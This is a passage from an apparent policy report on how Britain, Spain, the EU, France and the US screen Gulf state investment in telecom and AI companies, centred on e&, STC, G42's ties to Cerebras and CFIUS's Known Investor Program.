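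The British government treated this agreement as the acquisition. The government's *The rights and interests conferred to Emirates Telecommunications Group Company PJSC* (2024) finds that the agreement would enable e& "materially to influence the policy" of Vodafone. The risk came from Vodafone's role in supplying many parts of central government, contributing to the country's cyber security and supporting the government's telecom initiatives at home and abroad.

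The final order of January 24, 2024 let the agreement stand on three conditions, which Commsrisk quotes. The companies must notify the government if the agreement ends or changes in certain ways. They must meet requirements on who sits on Vodafone's board and its committees, and on what those committees do. Vodafone also had to set up a National Security Committee to oversee sensitive work.

These terms are much lighter than those ST Telemedia accepted for Global Crossing, at least in the published summary, which lists no conditions on equipment, engineers or the location of data. The difference seems reasonable, since an investor with 14.6 percent and one director can't choose the network's staff. Britain has imposed stricter terms in other cases. Dechert lists orders that put a government observer on a subsidiary's board and required some directors to pass security vetting.

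The main lesson for AI investors is that CFIUS often could not review a stake like this one in an inland data center company, while Britain needed only a finding of material influence. If a Gulf fund took the same rights in a British data center company, the government could call in the deal without first classifying the company.

Spain dealt with a smaller Gulf stake partly by buying shares itself. In September 2023 the Saudi carrier STC, 64 percent owned by Saudi Arabia's PIF, announced that it had acquired a 9.9 percent interest in Telefónica for €2.1 billion, with 4.9 percent held directly in shares and 5 percent through financial instruments. Spanish law requires approval when an investor controlled by a non-EU government reaches 10 percent. The threshold is 5 percent for companies with defense activities, and Telefónica works for the Spanish armed forces. Dividing its interest between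 shares and financial instruments kept STC just below both thresholds until it asked for permission.

In December 2023 the Spanish government told SEPI, its industrial holding company, to buy up to 10 percent of Telefónica. SEPI reached 10 percent in May 2024, giving the Spanish state a stake at least as large as the Saudi state could hold without further approval. In November 2024 the cabinet allowed STC to raise its voting stake to 9.97 percent, and an STC executive joined Telefónica's board in early 2025.

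Buying its own stake gave Madrid a lasting voice on the board without requiring it to prove that STC was a risk. But the stake cost more than €2 billion, and a shareholder's vote does little to stop a leak or find a compromised router. Any security terms attached to STC's approval are also less well documented than the British terms for Vodafone. A government that wants both the foreign money and some control can still buy a matching stake. Germany used the same method in 2018 to keep a Chinese state buyer out altogether.

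### State money as a subsidy

Another EU law, the Foreign Subsidies Regulation, addresses whether a foreign state's money distorts competition and leaves security to national governments. Since 2023, it has required companies to notify the Commission of large deals and wait for its decision before closing. The duty applies if the target or another merging party is established in the EU and has turnover there of at least €500 million, and if the companies have received at least €50 million from non-EU states in the past three years (Cleary Gottlieb, *First Merger Commitments Adopted Under the EU Foreign Subsidies Regulation*, 2024). The Commission first asks whether any of that money was a subsidy, meaning a benefit that the market would not have given, and then whether the subsidy distorts competition in the EU.

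The first in-depth merger case also concerned e&. In 2023 it agreed to buy 50 percent plus one share of PPF Telecom's businesses in Slovakia, Hungary, Bulgaria and Serbia (Kinstellar (2025)). The companies told the Commission that e& and its owner, the Emirates Investment Authority, formed a single undertaking, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Learnings from the first FSR Phase II merger decision*. The Commission could therefore examine money that had gone to the fund as well as to e&.

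The most important subsidy was an implicit state guarantee. Under Emirati law, ordinary bankruptcy rules applied to a state-owned company only if its articles of association opted into them, and those of e& did not. BCLP's *The Commission publishes its first decision under the Foreign Subsidies Regulation* explains that, in the Commission's reasoning, lenders could therefore expect the state to rescue the company. A borrower with such backing can raise money more cheaply and take bigger risks than its competitors. The fund had also received grants and loans from the Emirati finance ministry.

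A large term loan to e& did not count as a subsidy, even though government-controlled banks provided part of it, because they lent on the same terms as a private bank. By the same reasoning, a state lender's share of a loan to an AI data center is much easier to defend if private banks join on equal terms.

The Commission did not think the subsidies had helped e& win the deal, since it was the only bidder and could afford the price. Its concern was that state money could later finance PPF's operations in the EU and make it indifferent to risk (BCLP's *Commission’s first decision under the Foreign Subsidies Regulation authorising a concentration*). In September 2024 the Commission approved the purchase in return for ten-year commitments. According to Cleary Gottlieb, e& agreed to bring its articles into line with ordinary Emirati bankruptcy law, and neither it nor the fund would finance PPF's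 EU activities, except in cases such as emergencies. Other dealings between them had to be on market terms, and e& promised to tell the Commission about future acquisitions too small to require notification.

Ending the formal guarantee may change less than it appears to, because creditors may still assume that Abu Dhabi would not let its national telecom company fail, whatever the articles provide. The ban on financing is firmer, but it would cause much more difficulty in AI deals. A telecom company with paying customers can operate without its owner's cash, but a sovereign fund usually enters a data center business to pay for expansion. If the Commission imposed the same ban there, it could remove the main reason for the deal.

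The Commission accepted a similar change to a state company's articles of association in November 2025, when it cleared the takeover of the German chemicals maker Covestro by ADNOC, Abu Dhabi's national oil company. In both cases, the Gulf state-owned buyer had to accept conditions but kept its deal. Many AI investments would not face this review, because a young laboratory or a new data center company may have far less than the required €500 million in EU turnover. The Commission can still investigate subsidies on its own initiative.

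### The regimes compared

The table gives the main rules. The details differ by sector, and the EU screening rules are those that will apply from 2028.

| Regime | Main trigger | State investors | Conditions | Closed deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK security law | Filing above 25 percent in 17 sectors; call-in from material influence in any sector | No separate test | Yes, by final order | Call-in for up to five years |
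| Germany | 10 percent in critical infrastructure, 20 percent in AI and chips, 25 percent elsewhere | State control is a stated factor | Yes | Review possible for up to five years after signing |
| Spain | 10 percent in sensitive sectors, 5 percent in defense | Non-EU state control triggers approval at 10 percent in any sector | Yes | No legal effect without a required approval |
| EU screening rules | Common minimum list, including AI; countries set the details | State control is a factor | National governments decide | Call-in for at least 15 months |
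| EU subsidies law | €500 million EU turnover and €50 million of foreign state money | State money is the subject of the test | Yes, by commitments | Can investigate subsidies on its own initiative |

Canada gives enhanced security scrutiny to investments of any value by state-owned or state-influenced buyers. In 2022 it ordered three Chinese companies to sell their stakes in lithium miners. Japan requires prior filing for stakes as small as 1 percent in listed companies in sensitive sectors. State-owned investors cannot normally use the exemption for passive holders, though a sovereign fund can apply to the finance ministry for accreditation to use it.

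Australia has the broadest screening of new facilities. A foreign government investor generally needs approval to start a new business there or buy an interest in land, whatever the price. A Gulf fund that built an AI campus near Sydney would face review from the beginning, whereas the same project in Texas would usually fall outside CFIUS's jurisdiction.

### The planned French-Emirati campus

France is the main European test of how a government handles a new AI site backed by Gulf money. In February 2025 France and the United Arab Emirates announced plans for a one-gigawatt AI campus costing €30 billion to €50 billion. In May the Abu Dhabi investor MGX, the French state investment bank Bpifrance, the French AI laboratory Mistral and the American chip designer Nvidia presented a joint project for a site near Paris. They planned to start construction in the second half of 2026, begin operations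 in 2028 and eventually reach 1.4 gigawatts.

Little is public about security screening of the project. The announcements covered money, electric power and dates. The French finance ministry screens foreign investment but publishes yearly totals, not individual decisions. If it has cleared the project, with or without conditions, outsiders would probably learn of it only from the partners.

It is also unclear whether the law required a review. French screening covers AI, but it applies when a foreign investor takes control of a French company, buys all or part of a business, or, for investors from outside the EU, passes 25 percent of the votes. The ministry's guidelines exclude the creation of an entirely new business. Whether a review was required could therefore depend largely on whether MGX helped found the campus company or bought into it later. The timing of an investment matters in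 the same way under the US rules for start-ups.

France may have less need of a formal review because Bpifrance, a state bank, is a partner in the venture. Depending on the rights it negotiated, Bpifrance can see the contracts and object to a supplier or a tenant. Its interests are mixed because it also has to make the project succeed. The partners have not published the terms that would show how much power it has over access to the machines.

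## Gulf investors in US AI chip companies, 2022 to 2026

While European governments were attaching conditions to Gulf stakes in telecom companies, CFIUS was reviewing Gulf investments in two American start-ups that design AI chips. A Saudi fund had to sell its shares in one, Rain AI. In the other, Cerebras, the Abu Dhabi company G42 was a small shareholder and by far the largest customer, but CFIUS had clear legal authority to examine only the shareholding.

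### The Saudi fund that had to sell

Rain AI, which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, backed early on, was trying to build chips that would run AI models on much less power than ordinary processors. In 2022 Prosperity7, a venture capital fund owned by the Saudi state oil company Aramco, led a $25 million funding round for the company. Prosperity7 had to sell its stake the next year. *Gulf funds may be getting their wish for fast-track US deals* (Martin, 2026) lists this forced exit among Gulf investors' complaints about CFIUS, along with slow reviews and decisions that are hard to interpret.

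The President issued no order, so Prosperity7 presumably agreed to sell once it knew CFIUS wanted it to, as Huawei did with 3Leaf. CFIUS did not publish its reasons. Investors who lead a funding round often ask for a board seat or access to technical information, and either would have brought the stake under the rules for minority investments, regardless of its size.

In the same year, the Pentagon signed a ten-year contract with GlobalFoundries, which was mostly owned by Abu Dhabi's Mubadala, while Aramco's fund could not keep its stake in a start-up that had yet to sell chips in quantity. The two investors answer to different governments, which may fully explain the difference in treatment. But CFIUS had cleared the GlobalFoundries purchases before Washington worried much about China obtaining chip technology through the Gulf, and a new chip design is much easier to copy and send abroad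 than a factory. The public record doesn't show which of these factors mattered.

### G42 as shareholder and customer

Cerebras, based in Sunnyvale, California, makes AI processors the size of a whole silicon wafer. The *Prospectus Summary* of its September 2024 filing, made for its first attempt at a stock listing, describes the chip as 57 times larger than the leading graphics processor, the usual kind of AI chip.

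G42 builds data centers and sells cloud computing and AI services. It is state-linked but isn't a sovereign wealth fund. Its owners in June 2024 included Mubadala, Microsoft, the American investment firm Silver Lake, the Dalio family's investment office and a member of Abu Dhabi's Royal Group, according to Cerebras' *Dilution* (2024), another part of the prospectus. It doesn't give the size of their stakes. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, was also the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates.

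The relationship started with a small investment, and G42 became a customer in 2023. By the middle of 2024 the two companies had made these agreements:

| Date | Agreement | Amount | What G42 would get |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | Share purchase | $40 million | About 1 percent of Cerebras |
| 2023 | Cloud services and orders for three computing clusters | $65.1 million of revenue that year | Clusters, data center space and operating services |
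| April 2024 | Commitment to place orders, with payment in advance | $300 million | Computing systems, or a refund of unspent money plus the parts already bought |
| May 2024 | Share purchase agreement | $335 million | 22.9 million shares, to be bought by April 15, 2025 |
| May 2024 | Commitment to buy systems and support | $1.43 billion | Agreed prices through 2025 |

Under the 2024 agreement, G42 was to pay $14.66 a share, little more than half the price it had paid in 2021. The purchase would raise its stake to more than 5 percent of the company. If G42 also placed a single new order of more than $500 million, beyond the $1.43 billion it had already promised, it could buy more shares, worth 10 percent of the order, at a 17.5 percent discount.

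G42 supplied 83 percent of Cerebras's revenue in 2023 and 87 percent in the first half of 2024, when it accounted for about $119 million of the company's $136.4 million in revenue.

### The concern about China

American officials mainly feared that Cerebras' technology would reach China through Abu Dhabi, rather than that Abu Dhabi itself would misuse it. GovConExec describes a wider concern in Washington that China was using Gulf companies to get advanced AI technology. In the terms of CFIUS's risk analysis, G42, like the fund in the Ohio example, was a threat because of whom it might share the technology with.

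G42's best-documented links to China were commercial. It had used Huawei equipment, and its investment arm had held shares in Chinese technology companies. In November 2023 The New York Times reported that American intelligence agencies had warned about its work with Chinese companies. In January 2024 Mike Gallagher, the Republican chairman of the House committee on competition with China, asked the Commerce Department to consider trade restrictions on G42. He alleged that its chief executive, Peng Xiao, had ties to companies that supported the Chinese military.

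G42 denied any connection to the Chinese government or military but did not deny the business ties. Peng had said in December 2023 that G42 was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not keep both sets of partners, and the company then sold its Chinese holdings. Gallagher said he was "glad to see G42 reduce its investment exposure to Chinese companies", NBC Miami reported.

This evidence showed that G42 had the opportunity to pass technology to China and had close dealings with companies that would want it, but not that it had handed over an American chip or design. The intelligence may have shown more, but outsiders can't check it. The legal test is only what a buyer "might" do, so opportunity and association could be enough for CFIUS. Selling shares and replacing equipment reduce the opportunity, but they can't recover knowledge already transferred or prove that informal contacts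 have ended.

### Microsoft's assurance agreement

In April 2024 Microsoft announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42 for a minority stake, and its president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. CFIUS had no role, since an American company was investing in a foreign one. The US government still had leverage, because G42 wanted advanced American chips and Microsoft would need export licences to install them in the Emirates.

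The investment therefore came with an assurance agreement, a binding contract in which G42 accepted security conditions. G42 had to cut ties with Huawei and remove Chinese equipment from its operations. According to EnterpriseAM's *G42 cleared to buy non-voting shares in chipmaker Cerebras*, G42 also agreed to sell all its Chinese investments. Other terms covered physical security, cybersecurity, export control compliance and checks on who was using the technology.

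Microsoft has described this agreement as a contract between itself and G42, developed in consultation with both governments, though press accounts often describe it as an agreement with the United States. The distinction affects who can enforce it. Smith said in May 2024 that if G42 broke its promises, Microsoft could seek damages through arbitration in London.

Four US agencies signed the Global Crossing agreement of 2003 and could check compliance themselves, whereas the G42 agreement relies on Microsoft to enforce it. Microsoft may be better than an agency at noticing misuse of its own systems, but it owns part of G42 and earns money from the partnership, so it has reasons to settle a breach quietly. Any arbitration award would go to Microsoft, although the US government would bear most of the harm from a leak.

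Export licences provide a second means of enforcement. In late 2024 the Commerce Department let Microsoft bring advanced chips to a site it operated in the Emirates, on condition that Microsoft bar people who were from countries under a US arms embargo or on the Entity List. Commerce can penalize a company that breaches its licence or refuse to grant it another. This is a stronger threat than arbitration as long as G42 needs American chips, but it would weaken if Washington dropped the licence requirement.

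The known access rules concern Microsoft's technology, and there is no public evidence that they also covered Cerebras machines. G42's break with Huawei applied to the whole company, so it was directly relevant to the Cerebras review.

### The delayed stock listing

Cerebras and G42 notified CFIUS of a sale of voting shares to G42. They then changed the deal to non-voting shares, amended the notice, and argued that CFIUS did not need to review it. In September 2024 they asked to withdraw the notice. Withdrawal requires CFIUS's approval, so they could not end the case simply by deciding that the filing had been unnecessary.

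Cerebras had planned to list its shares in mid-October. *Cerebras Likely to Delay Plans of Going Public* (Edwards, 2024) relayed a Reuters report that the review would probably delay the listing. The investment under review was small compared with the company's contracts, but buyers of the new shares would have had to guess how a bad outcome might affect a customer that supplied 87 percent of revenue.

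The deal seemed close to approval in late 2024, according to *Cerebras IPO further delayed as U.S. national security review drags on*, a March 2025 Reuters report published by CP24. Gulf investors had expected the new administration to be friendlier, but at first it was slower. Two months after it took office, the Treasury post that oversees CFIUS was still vacant. The remaining staff had the authority to approve the deal, but several CFIUS lawyers told Reuters that G42's past ties to Huawei made this politically risky. Some thought that mass dismissals elsewhere in the government had made officials more cautious.

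On March 31, 2025, Cerebras announced that it had resolved "all open issues" with CFIUS, as Bloomberg Law's *Chipmaker Cerebras Says US Signs Off on UAE Tie Ahead of IPO* (2025) reported. Cerebras's chief executive, Andrew Feldman, thanked President Trump and the Emirati leadership.

News reports called this a clearance, which could mean several things. CFIUS may have agreed that it had no jurisdiction, let the companies withdraw without deciding whether it did, or finished its review and found no unresolved risk, possibly after imposing terms. A finding of no unresolved risk would be a useful precedent for other Gulf investors in chip companies. Permission to withdraw would be a weak precedent and would also have left G42 without a safe harbor.

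Cerebras still withdrew its plan to list on October 3, 2025, days after raising $1.1 billion privately at a valuation of $8.1 billion, according to Renaissance Capital's *AI-focused chip developer Cerebras Systems withdraws estimated $800 million IPO* (2025). In December, as Cerebras prepared another attempt to list, its list of investors no longer included G42. Semafor's *Abu Dhabi-based G42 taps out of Cerebras* (2025) called this a divestment, but mentioned only the 1 percent stake from 2021. It is unclear whether G42 completed the $335 million purchase. Neither company answered Semafor's questions.

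No public order forced G42's exit, unlike Prosperity7's. G42 probably left because its presence had already delayed one Cerebras listing and the company did not want it to delay another. An investor can therefore clear a review and still leave because of the delay the review caused.

Cerebras filed publicly again in April 2026 and sold 30 million shares at $185 each in May. The shares rose almost 70 percent on May 14, their first day of trading (Garfinkle (2026)). The offering raised about $6.38 billion before costs (Cerebras (2026)), compared with the $800 million that Renaissance Capital had estimated for the first attempt. The delay did the company no obvious harm, though Cerebras could not have counted on this. In the meantime, demand for AI chips had grown enormously, and the company had won a multibillion-dollar contract with OpenAI.

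### Do non-voting shares fall outside review?

The companies' claim is too broad as a general rule. Under the rules, a minority stake comes under review if it carries a board or observer seat, technical access, or a say in decisions about the technology. Voting rights are not on that list, so a non-voting share with an observer seat is covered, and a voting share with no special rights may not be. Removing G42's votes would have settled the matter only if G42 had none of the three rights.

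The prospectus's main account of the G42 relationship mentions no board seat, and a stake of about 5 percent would not normally give control. G42's access to technical information is harder to assess. Cerebras expected the machines in the $1.43 billion agreement to be in buildings that G42 or its affiliates leased, with G42 overseeing their operation, so G42's staff would have learned a good deal about how the systems worked.

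Two points favor the companies. First, the regulation covers information needed to design, make or test a critical technology, and a customer can run a machine for years without learning how to make its processor. Second, the investment itself must give the investor access to that information, and G42 would have obtained its knowledge as a customer, under contracts it could have signed without owning a share.

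The second point is weaker here than usual because the parties tied the shares to the orders. They signed the share purchase agreement and the $1.43 billion commitment in the same month, and the option let G42 acquire more shares by buying more machines. A reviewer could reasonably treat the shares and the orders as a single bargain and ask what G42 would learn from both together.

Under the 2024 terms, G42 could also convert each share into one ordinary voting share whenever it liked, after a promised wait until July 31, 2025, less than a year from the date of the prospectus. Because G42 controlled the timing, the wait was short, and the ratio was fixed, there is a good argument under the tests that CFIUS applies to convertible notes for treating the shares as voting shares from the start. Votes alone, however, would not have made the stake a covered investment.

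Cerebras' May 2026 prospectus keeps the convertible non-voting class but also includes a class with 20 votes a share, so converted shares, with one vote each, would have had little influence.

The first prospectus also covered the possibility that the government would block the share purchase. In that case, according to the *Risk Factors* chapter, the two companies would try to agree on an "economic solution" that gave G42 the same financial result, though they had not discussed what form it might take. A payment linked to the share price, for instance, would give G42 the profit without any shares. This would not necessarily evade the rules, which are about influence and access, but a ban on the shares might have changed little, since G42 would have kept its financial interest, its contracts and its machines.

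The legal question affects the duty to file as well as jurisdiction. If G42's shares had carried even one of the listed rights, the export licence test would probably have made a filing mandatory, because Cerebras has needed a licence to export its advanced systems to the Emirates since October 2023. Cerebras called its filing a "voluntary notice", but the regulations use that term for any full notice, so it does not show whether the companies had to file.

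### The customer that investment screening misses

CFIUS reviews investments, and an order for computers, however large, counts as one only if the contract gives the customer power over the company's important decisions. A customer can gain similar influence in practice when the company depends on its orders, but the rules set no threshold for that dependence.

G42's influence over Cerebras in 2024 came much more from its orders than from its shares. It had paid $300 million in advance. If it placed no orders, it could demand back whatever Cerebras had not yet paid to suppliers and take over the parts bought with the rest. Under those terms, and with $90.9 million in cash at the end of June, Cerebras would have found it very hard to refuse if G42 wanted a particular design, faster delivery or a new site abroad. A shareholder with 5 percent, by contrast, can be outvoted. Cerebras also told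 investors that the advance payments gave G42 access to a significant part of its early production.

CFIUS opposed Broadcom's bid for Qualcomm partly because Broadcom might cut the research that kept the American company ahead. A customer that provides 87 percent of a company's revenue could do comparable damage by leaving, and nobody would have to file a notice with CFIUS first.

Export controls did not fill this gap either. Cerebras had a licence to send one of its earlier systems to G42 in the Emirates, but all the machines G42 had ordered by mid-2024 were in the United States or going there, so they needed no export licence. G42 also owned a cloud service, Condor Galaxy, through which Cerebras sold computing. A state-linked foreign company could therefore own AI supercomputers on American soil without buying a US business or exporting a chip. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed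 that cloud providers verify their foreign customers and report those training large models. This would have addressed some of the risk from rented machines, but checking who rents the machines is not the same as reviewing who owns them.

Cerebras remained dependent on Abu Dhabi customers after G42 disappeared from its investor list. In 2025 G42 supplied 24 percent of Cerebras' $510 million revenue and the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence supplied 62 percent, a combined 86 percent, according to Quartr's *Registration filing*. The university is a separate customer, but its first big order, for $350 million, counted towards G42's $1.43 billion commitment. Cerebras had said that any third party buying under that commitment would hire G42 or its affiliates to run the machines.

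There are good reasons not to screen customers the way CFIUS screens owners. A young chip company needs a first big order, and American buyers had been slow to place one. Feldman told Garfinkle that Cerebras had set out to win one large customer, learn from it and then find others. G42 also depended on Cerebras, because it had paid in advance for machines that few other companies could supply. A rule that delayed such orders by months might have weakened Cerebras or pushed G42 towards a foreign supplier.

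OpenAI should supply a substantial part of Cerebras's future revenue, so Abu Dhabi's share will probably fall. Cerebras still names G42 and the university among the customers it most needs to keep, and it plans to install up to 40 megawatts of computing in Abu Dhabi. Those machines will need export licences, which will give the US government a say in the relationship that it did not have while the machines were in the United States.

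## A fast track for partners and new divestment orders, 2025 to 2026

CFIUS was still deciding what to do about G42's Cerebras shares when President Trump changed the policy it works under. The White House's *America First Investment Policy* (2025), a memorandum of February 21, promised easier entry for investors from allies and partners, "some of whom have tremendous sovereign wealth funds", and tighter limits on China.

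### Distance from adversaries

The policy eases restrictions on investment in sensitive American companies in proportion to an investor's "verifiable distance and independence" from the investment practices of China and other adversaries (Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia, and Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro). Trump ordered a fast track for investors from certain allied and partner countries, provided they accept security terms and avoid partnering with adversaries. The memorandum does not penalize state ownership, although the law still has stricter rules for state buyers. It focuses on the investor's other business ties, which were also the main issue with G42.

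Trump told agencies to use every legal means to keep investors affiliated with China out of technology, critical infrastructure, energy and several other sectors. He wrote that China often invests through partner companies or funds in third countries, so a Gulf fund that invests alongside Chinese investors can expect questions about them. The administration has since discussed a US-China "Board of Investment". Debevoise's *CFIUS Modernization* (2026) suggests that the board might give some non-sensitive Chinese investments more clarity in advance, but Dechert describes the idea as undefined and warns against reading it as a change in CFIUS's powers.

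Passive investment remains welcome from every country, including China. The memorandum defines it more narrowly than the CFIUS rules do, as a stake with no voting rights, no governance rights, no managerial influence and no access to nonpublic technical information. G42's non-voting shares in Cerebras might have qualified, depending on what G42's staff could learn about Cerebras's machines.

Trump also wrote that his administration would stop using "overly bureaucratic, complex, and open-ended" mitigation agreements for investment from adversary countries. He added that mitigation agreements in general should consist of concrete actions that a company can finish within a set time. Removing Huawei equipment from Clearwire's network met that standard, but most of the Global Crossing contract did not, because staff screening, audits and inspections have to continue for as long as the foreign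 owner stays. A state-owned data center would need similar lasting protections. If CFIUS applied the new preference strictly to one, it might have to choose between a weak agreement and no deal.

The memorandum directs agencies to act within existing law and gives investors no right to enforce it in court, so a fund cannot sue on the ground that CFIUS ignored its independence from China.

### The greenfield pledge is not law

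By early December 2026 Congress had not granted the stronger CFIUS authority over greenfield projects that Trump had promised to seek.

In April 2025, Senator Bernie Moreno introduced a bill that would require CFIUS to review greenfield and brownfield (existing-site) investments by "foreign countries of concern" (U.S. Senate, 2025). The parties would have to file a short declaration. The bill went to the Senate Banking Committee the day it was introduced, and congress.wiki's *PROTECT Act of 2025* (2025) recorded no progress eight months later.

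House members raised the gap at a hearing in January 2026. Chris Pilkerton, the Treasury official who heads CFIUS, said greenfield investment was an area of ongoing focus and evaluation, according to Debevoise's *Key Takeaways from House Subcommittee Hearing on CFIUS* (2026). The House bills indexed in the Congressional Record's *Committee on Foreign Investment in the U.S* (2026) mostly concern other issues, such as land near sensitive sites and property around nuclear weapons facilities.

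Congress did legislate on American investment abroad. In October 2026 the Treasury Department's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026) proposed rules under a new law that bans some American investments in sensitive foreign technology companies and requires notice of others.

Moreno's bill would probably do little about Gulf money even if it passed. It covers only countries of concern, which are unlikely to include a Gulf partner that the administration is courting.

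### The Known Investor Program

The fast track became the Known Investor Program, which the Treasury announced in May 2025. It began with a pilot for some of the most frequent filers, chosen from different countries, who volunteered to complete a longer questionnaire than an ordinary filing requires. The Treasury keeps their names confidential. In February 2026 it published proposed eligibility tests and asked for comments. Pilkerton told The National in September 2026 that the program was still in its pilot phase and should start early in 2027.

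The fast track is meant to let CFIUS examine an investor before there is a deal. Pilkerton called this "super deep due diligence" that would let his staff concentrate on the transaction when it arrives. CFIUS would assess much of the threat in advance, leaving vulnerability and consequence for each case. Clifford Chance (2026) stresses that CFIUS would still review every deal individually. The fast track may therefore save little time when the buyer is well known and the target is hard to assess, as it would be if Mubadala bought a data center that trains frontier models.

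Pilkerton said the program would not "formally change the timetable", and CFIUS states that it will not change the Committee's jurisdiction or legal process. The mandatory filing requirement also remains. The law already lets CFIUS waive this requirement for a state-backed investor that has a history of cooperating with the Committee and shows that its government does not direct its investments. CFIUS granted no such waivers in 2025.

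The Treasury Department's *Request for Information Pertaining to the CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026) lists 15 proposed tests. The main ones are:

| Subject | What the investor would have to show |
|---|---|
| Filing record | Three separate deals filed in the past three years, and another expected within 12 months |
| Conduct | No CFIUS finding in five years of a material misstatement or a material breach of a mitigation agreement |
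| Blacklists | Neither the investor nor its parent is on any of six US lists of restricted companies |
| Location | Headquarters outside adversary countries, and no more than half of its staff in them |
| Owners | No more than 10 percent held by an adversary government or blacklisted company, and no more than 25 percent by any other investor from an adversary country |
| People | No director or officer who is a citizen of an adversary country or mainly based in one |
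| Equipment | No known use or resale of equipment from companies on three of the lists |

The filing test requires three filed deals, but CFIUS need only have cleared one of them, or told the parties that it could not decide on the basis of a short declaration. The test still favors investors that buy often and take stakes that give them influence. Investors from the United Arab Emirates submitted 61 notices and 15 declarations from 2023 to 2025, but all Qatari investors together submitted only five notices and two declarations, so Qatar's QIA might struggle to qualify. A fund that kept its stakes passive to stay outside CFIUS's jurisdiction could own billions of dollars of American shares and still fail the test because it had filed too little.

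### A Gulf fund with Chinese holdings

Suppose a Gulf sovereign fund has filed four American deals in three years. It also owns 8 percent of a Chinese battery maker and 30 percent of a Chinese logistics company, and has an office in Beijing.

The two Chinese holdings would not disqualify it. The tests concern who owns, runs and supplies an investor, and none bars an investor from owning Chinese companies.

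The Beijing office could be a bigger problem because the rule on officers covers senior and executive vice presidents. The fund would fail if the head of the office held such a title and was either based there or a Chinese citizen. It would also fail if it knowingly used Huawei routers in its own offices, because Huawei is on the Entity List. A telecom company it had invested in could use the same routers without affecting the fund, unless the fund included that company in its application.

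The applicant decides which companies under common ownership or control to enter, so the fund could leave out other entities that might complicate its application, such as a joint fund half-owned by a Chinese state company.

These connections would come up at the next stage, in a questionnaire that covers the applicant's investment partners and portfolio in adversary countries, its planned investments for the next two years and its expected pipeline for five. The questionnaire also covers subsidies from adversary governments and frequent co-investors. The Treasury has not published how much exposure would be too much. A fund with ordinary shareholdings in Chinese consumer companies can probably show enough distance, while one that invests in chips alongside a Chinese state fund would find it hard to meet Trump's condition about avoiding partnerships.

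A Gulf fund with Chinese holdings could therefore be eligible to apply under the proposed tests, but that would not mean CFIUS trusted it. G42's changes in 2024 addressed both stages, since removing Huawei equipment would matter for the threshold tests and selling its Chinese holdings would improve its questionnaire answers.

### Objections from both sides

Investors wanted a program that more of them could use. *Cleary Gottlieb Comments on CFIUS Known Investor Program and Process Streamlining* (Kaniecki, 2026) describes the law firm's goal as a "workable, broadly available program". The proposed tests give some reason for concern, since one vice president with a disqualifying nationality or one batch of listed equipment could exclude a large investor with no other ties to China.

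The questionnaire is also demanding. It asks how often the investor has used its veto rights in American companies, which investment partners it would turn away, and how its board members share what they learn. Some questions fit sovereign funds poorly. One asks which shareholders regularly attend meetings, though many of these funds have only one shareholder. Hughes Hubbard's *CFIUS Seeks Public Input on Proposed Known Investor Program* notes that the Treasury asked whether it should tailor the questions to different kinds of investor, including sovereign funds. The investor gets no guaranteed result or shorter deadline in return. HSF Kramer's *Observations on the 2025 CFIUS Annual Report* (2026) still called the practical benefits uncertain in September.

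The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank that favors a hard line on China and Iran, objected that the program addresses the wrong problem. Swift and Soh (2026), in *Strengthening Transparency, Eligibility, and Jurisdictional Scope in Foreign Investment Reviews*, argue that the main challenge is hidden ownership, and that a voluntary program collects information only on investors willing to identify themselves. They cite the Chinese group Fosun, which in 2015 bought Wright USA, an insurer of American intelligence officers. They say CFIUS examined the purchase only after Fosun had access to the insurer's records.

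They propose three changes:

- The government should enforce a disclosure law that would reveal who owns American shell companies. They estimate that a Treasury rule exempts more than 99 percent of the companies Congress meant to cover.
- The program should exclude investors from countries that the Commerce Department classes as non-market economies, and from countries that help adversaries evade sanctions or export controls.
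- Congress should extend CFIUS review to greenfield projects that are near sensitive sites, are in sectors with mandatory filing, or have investors connected to adversaries.

Swift and Soh overstate the legal gap when they write that an adversary can avoid CFIUS entirely by setting up an American company. CFIUS looks at who controls the company, and Canyon Bridge's American management did not save its bid for Lattice. Their practical point is stronger, because CFIUS has to find the owner first. But hidden ownership is a weak objection to letting in a large Gulf fund, whose owner is well known. The proposal about third countries matters more for the Gulf. Swift and Soh's examples are Turkey, Singapore, Myanmar and South Africa, and include no Gulf state. But officials had feared that American technology would reach China through Abu Dhabi, so such a test could exclude Emirati funds.

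### The record for 2025

The 2025 annual report from CFIUS covers the first year of the new policy. Kirkland & Ellis' *CFIUS at 50* (2026) supplies most of the comparisons with 2024.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Notices | 209 | 207 |
| Declarations | 116 | 140 |
| Declarations that CFIUS cleared | 91 | 92 |
| Notices that went to investigation | 116 | 114 |
| Notices cleared with mitigation | 16 | 15 |
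| Notices withdrawn and deals abandoned | 7 | 10 |
| Mitigation agreements and conditions monitored | 242 | 234 |
| Site visits by monitoring agencies | 79 | 40 |

The figures do not yet show easier treatment for partners. Investors from friendly countries file most declarations, and CFIUS cleared a smaller share of declarations than the year before. It requested a full notice for 26 percent of them, up from 15 percent. Parties abandoned ten deals, three for commercial reasons and seven because CFIUS found no terms that would remove the risk or the parties refused the terms it proposed.

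One year is a short period to judge by, and this one was unusual because lapses in government funding paused the review deadlines on active cases for more than 120 days in total and the Committee was short of staff.

CFIUS also continued to require mitigation. It ended 23 agreements and conditions in 2025 but attached new measures to 25 notices, the same number as in 2024. Some of these measures applied only while the parties were abandoning a deal or waiting for a decision. Site visits fell by half to 40, a drop Kirkland & Ellis attributes to the funding lapses. CFIUS had 234 agreements and conditions to monitor, so most received no visit during the year. Agencies also rely on outside auditors and company reports, but a rule about who may enter a server room is hard to check from a report.

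CFIUS identified thousands of possible non-notified transactions. It looked into 90 of them, opened official inquiries into 62 and requested filings for nine. A company that skips a voluntary filing is therefore unlikely to hear from CFIUS in any one year, though contact is presumably much more likely for a state-backed purchase in AI.

### How far the country figures go

Investors from the Emirates submitted 18 notices in 2025, behind China with 33 and Japan with 23. These figures include refiled notices and count a deal once for each country its buyers come from. When CFIUS counts distinct deals instead, the top three are Japan, the Emirates and Canada. China's absence suggests that many of its notices were repeats. The Emirates are among the most active investors on both counts, but CFIUS does not publish the number of distinct deals for each country.

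The report also does not break down outcomes by country, so readers cannot tell how many of the 18 notices ended in clearance, mitigation or abandonment, or whether CFIUS treats Emirati investment better or worse than Japanese investment.

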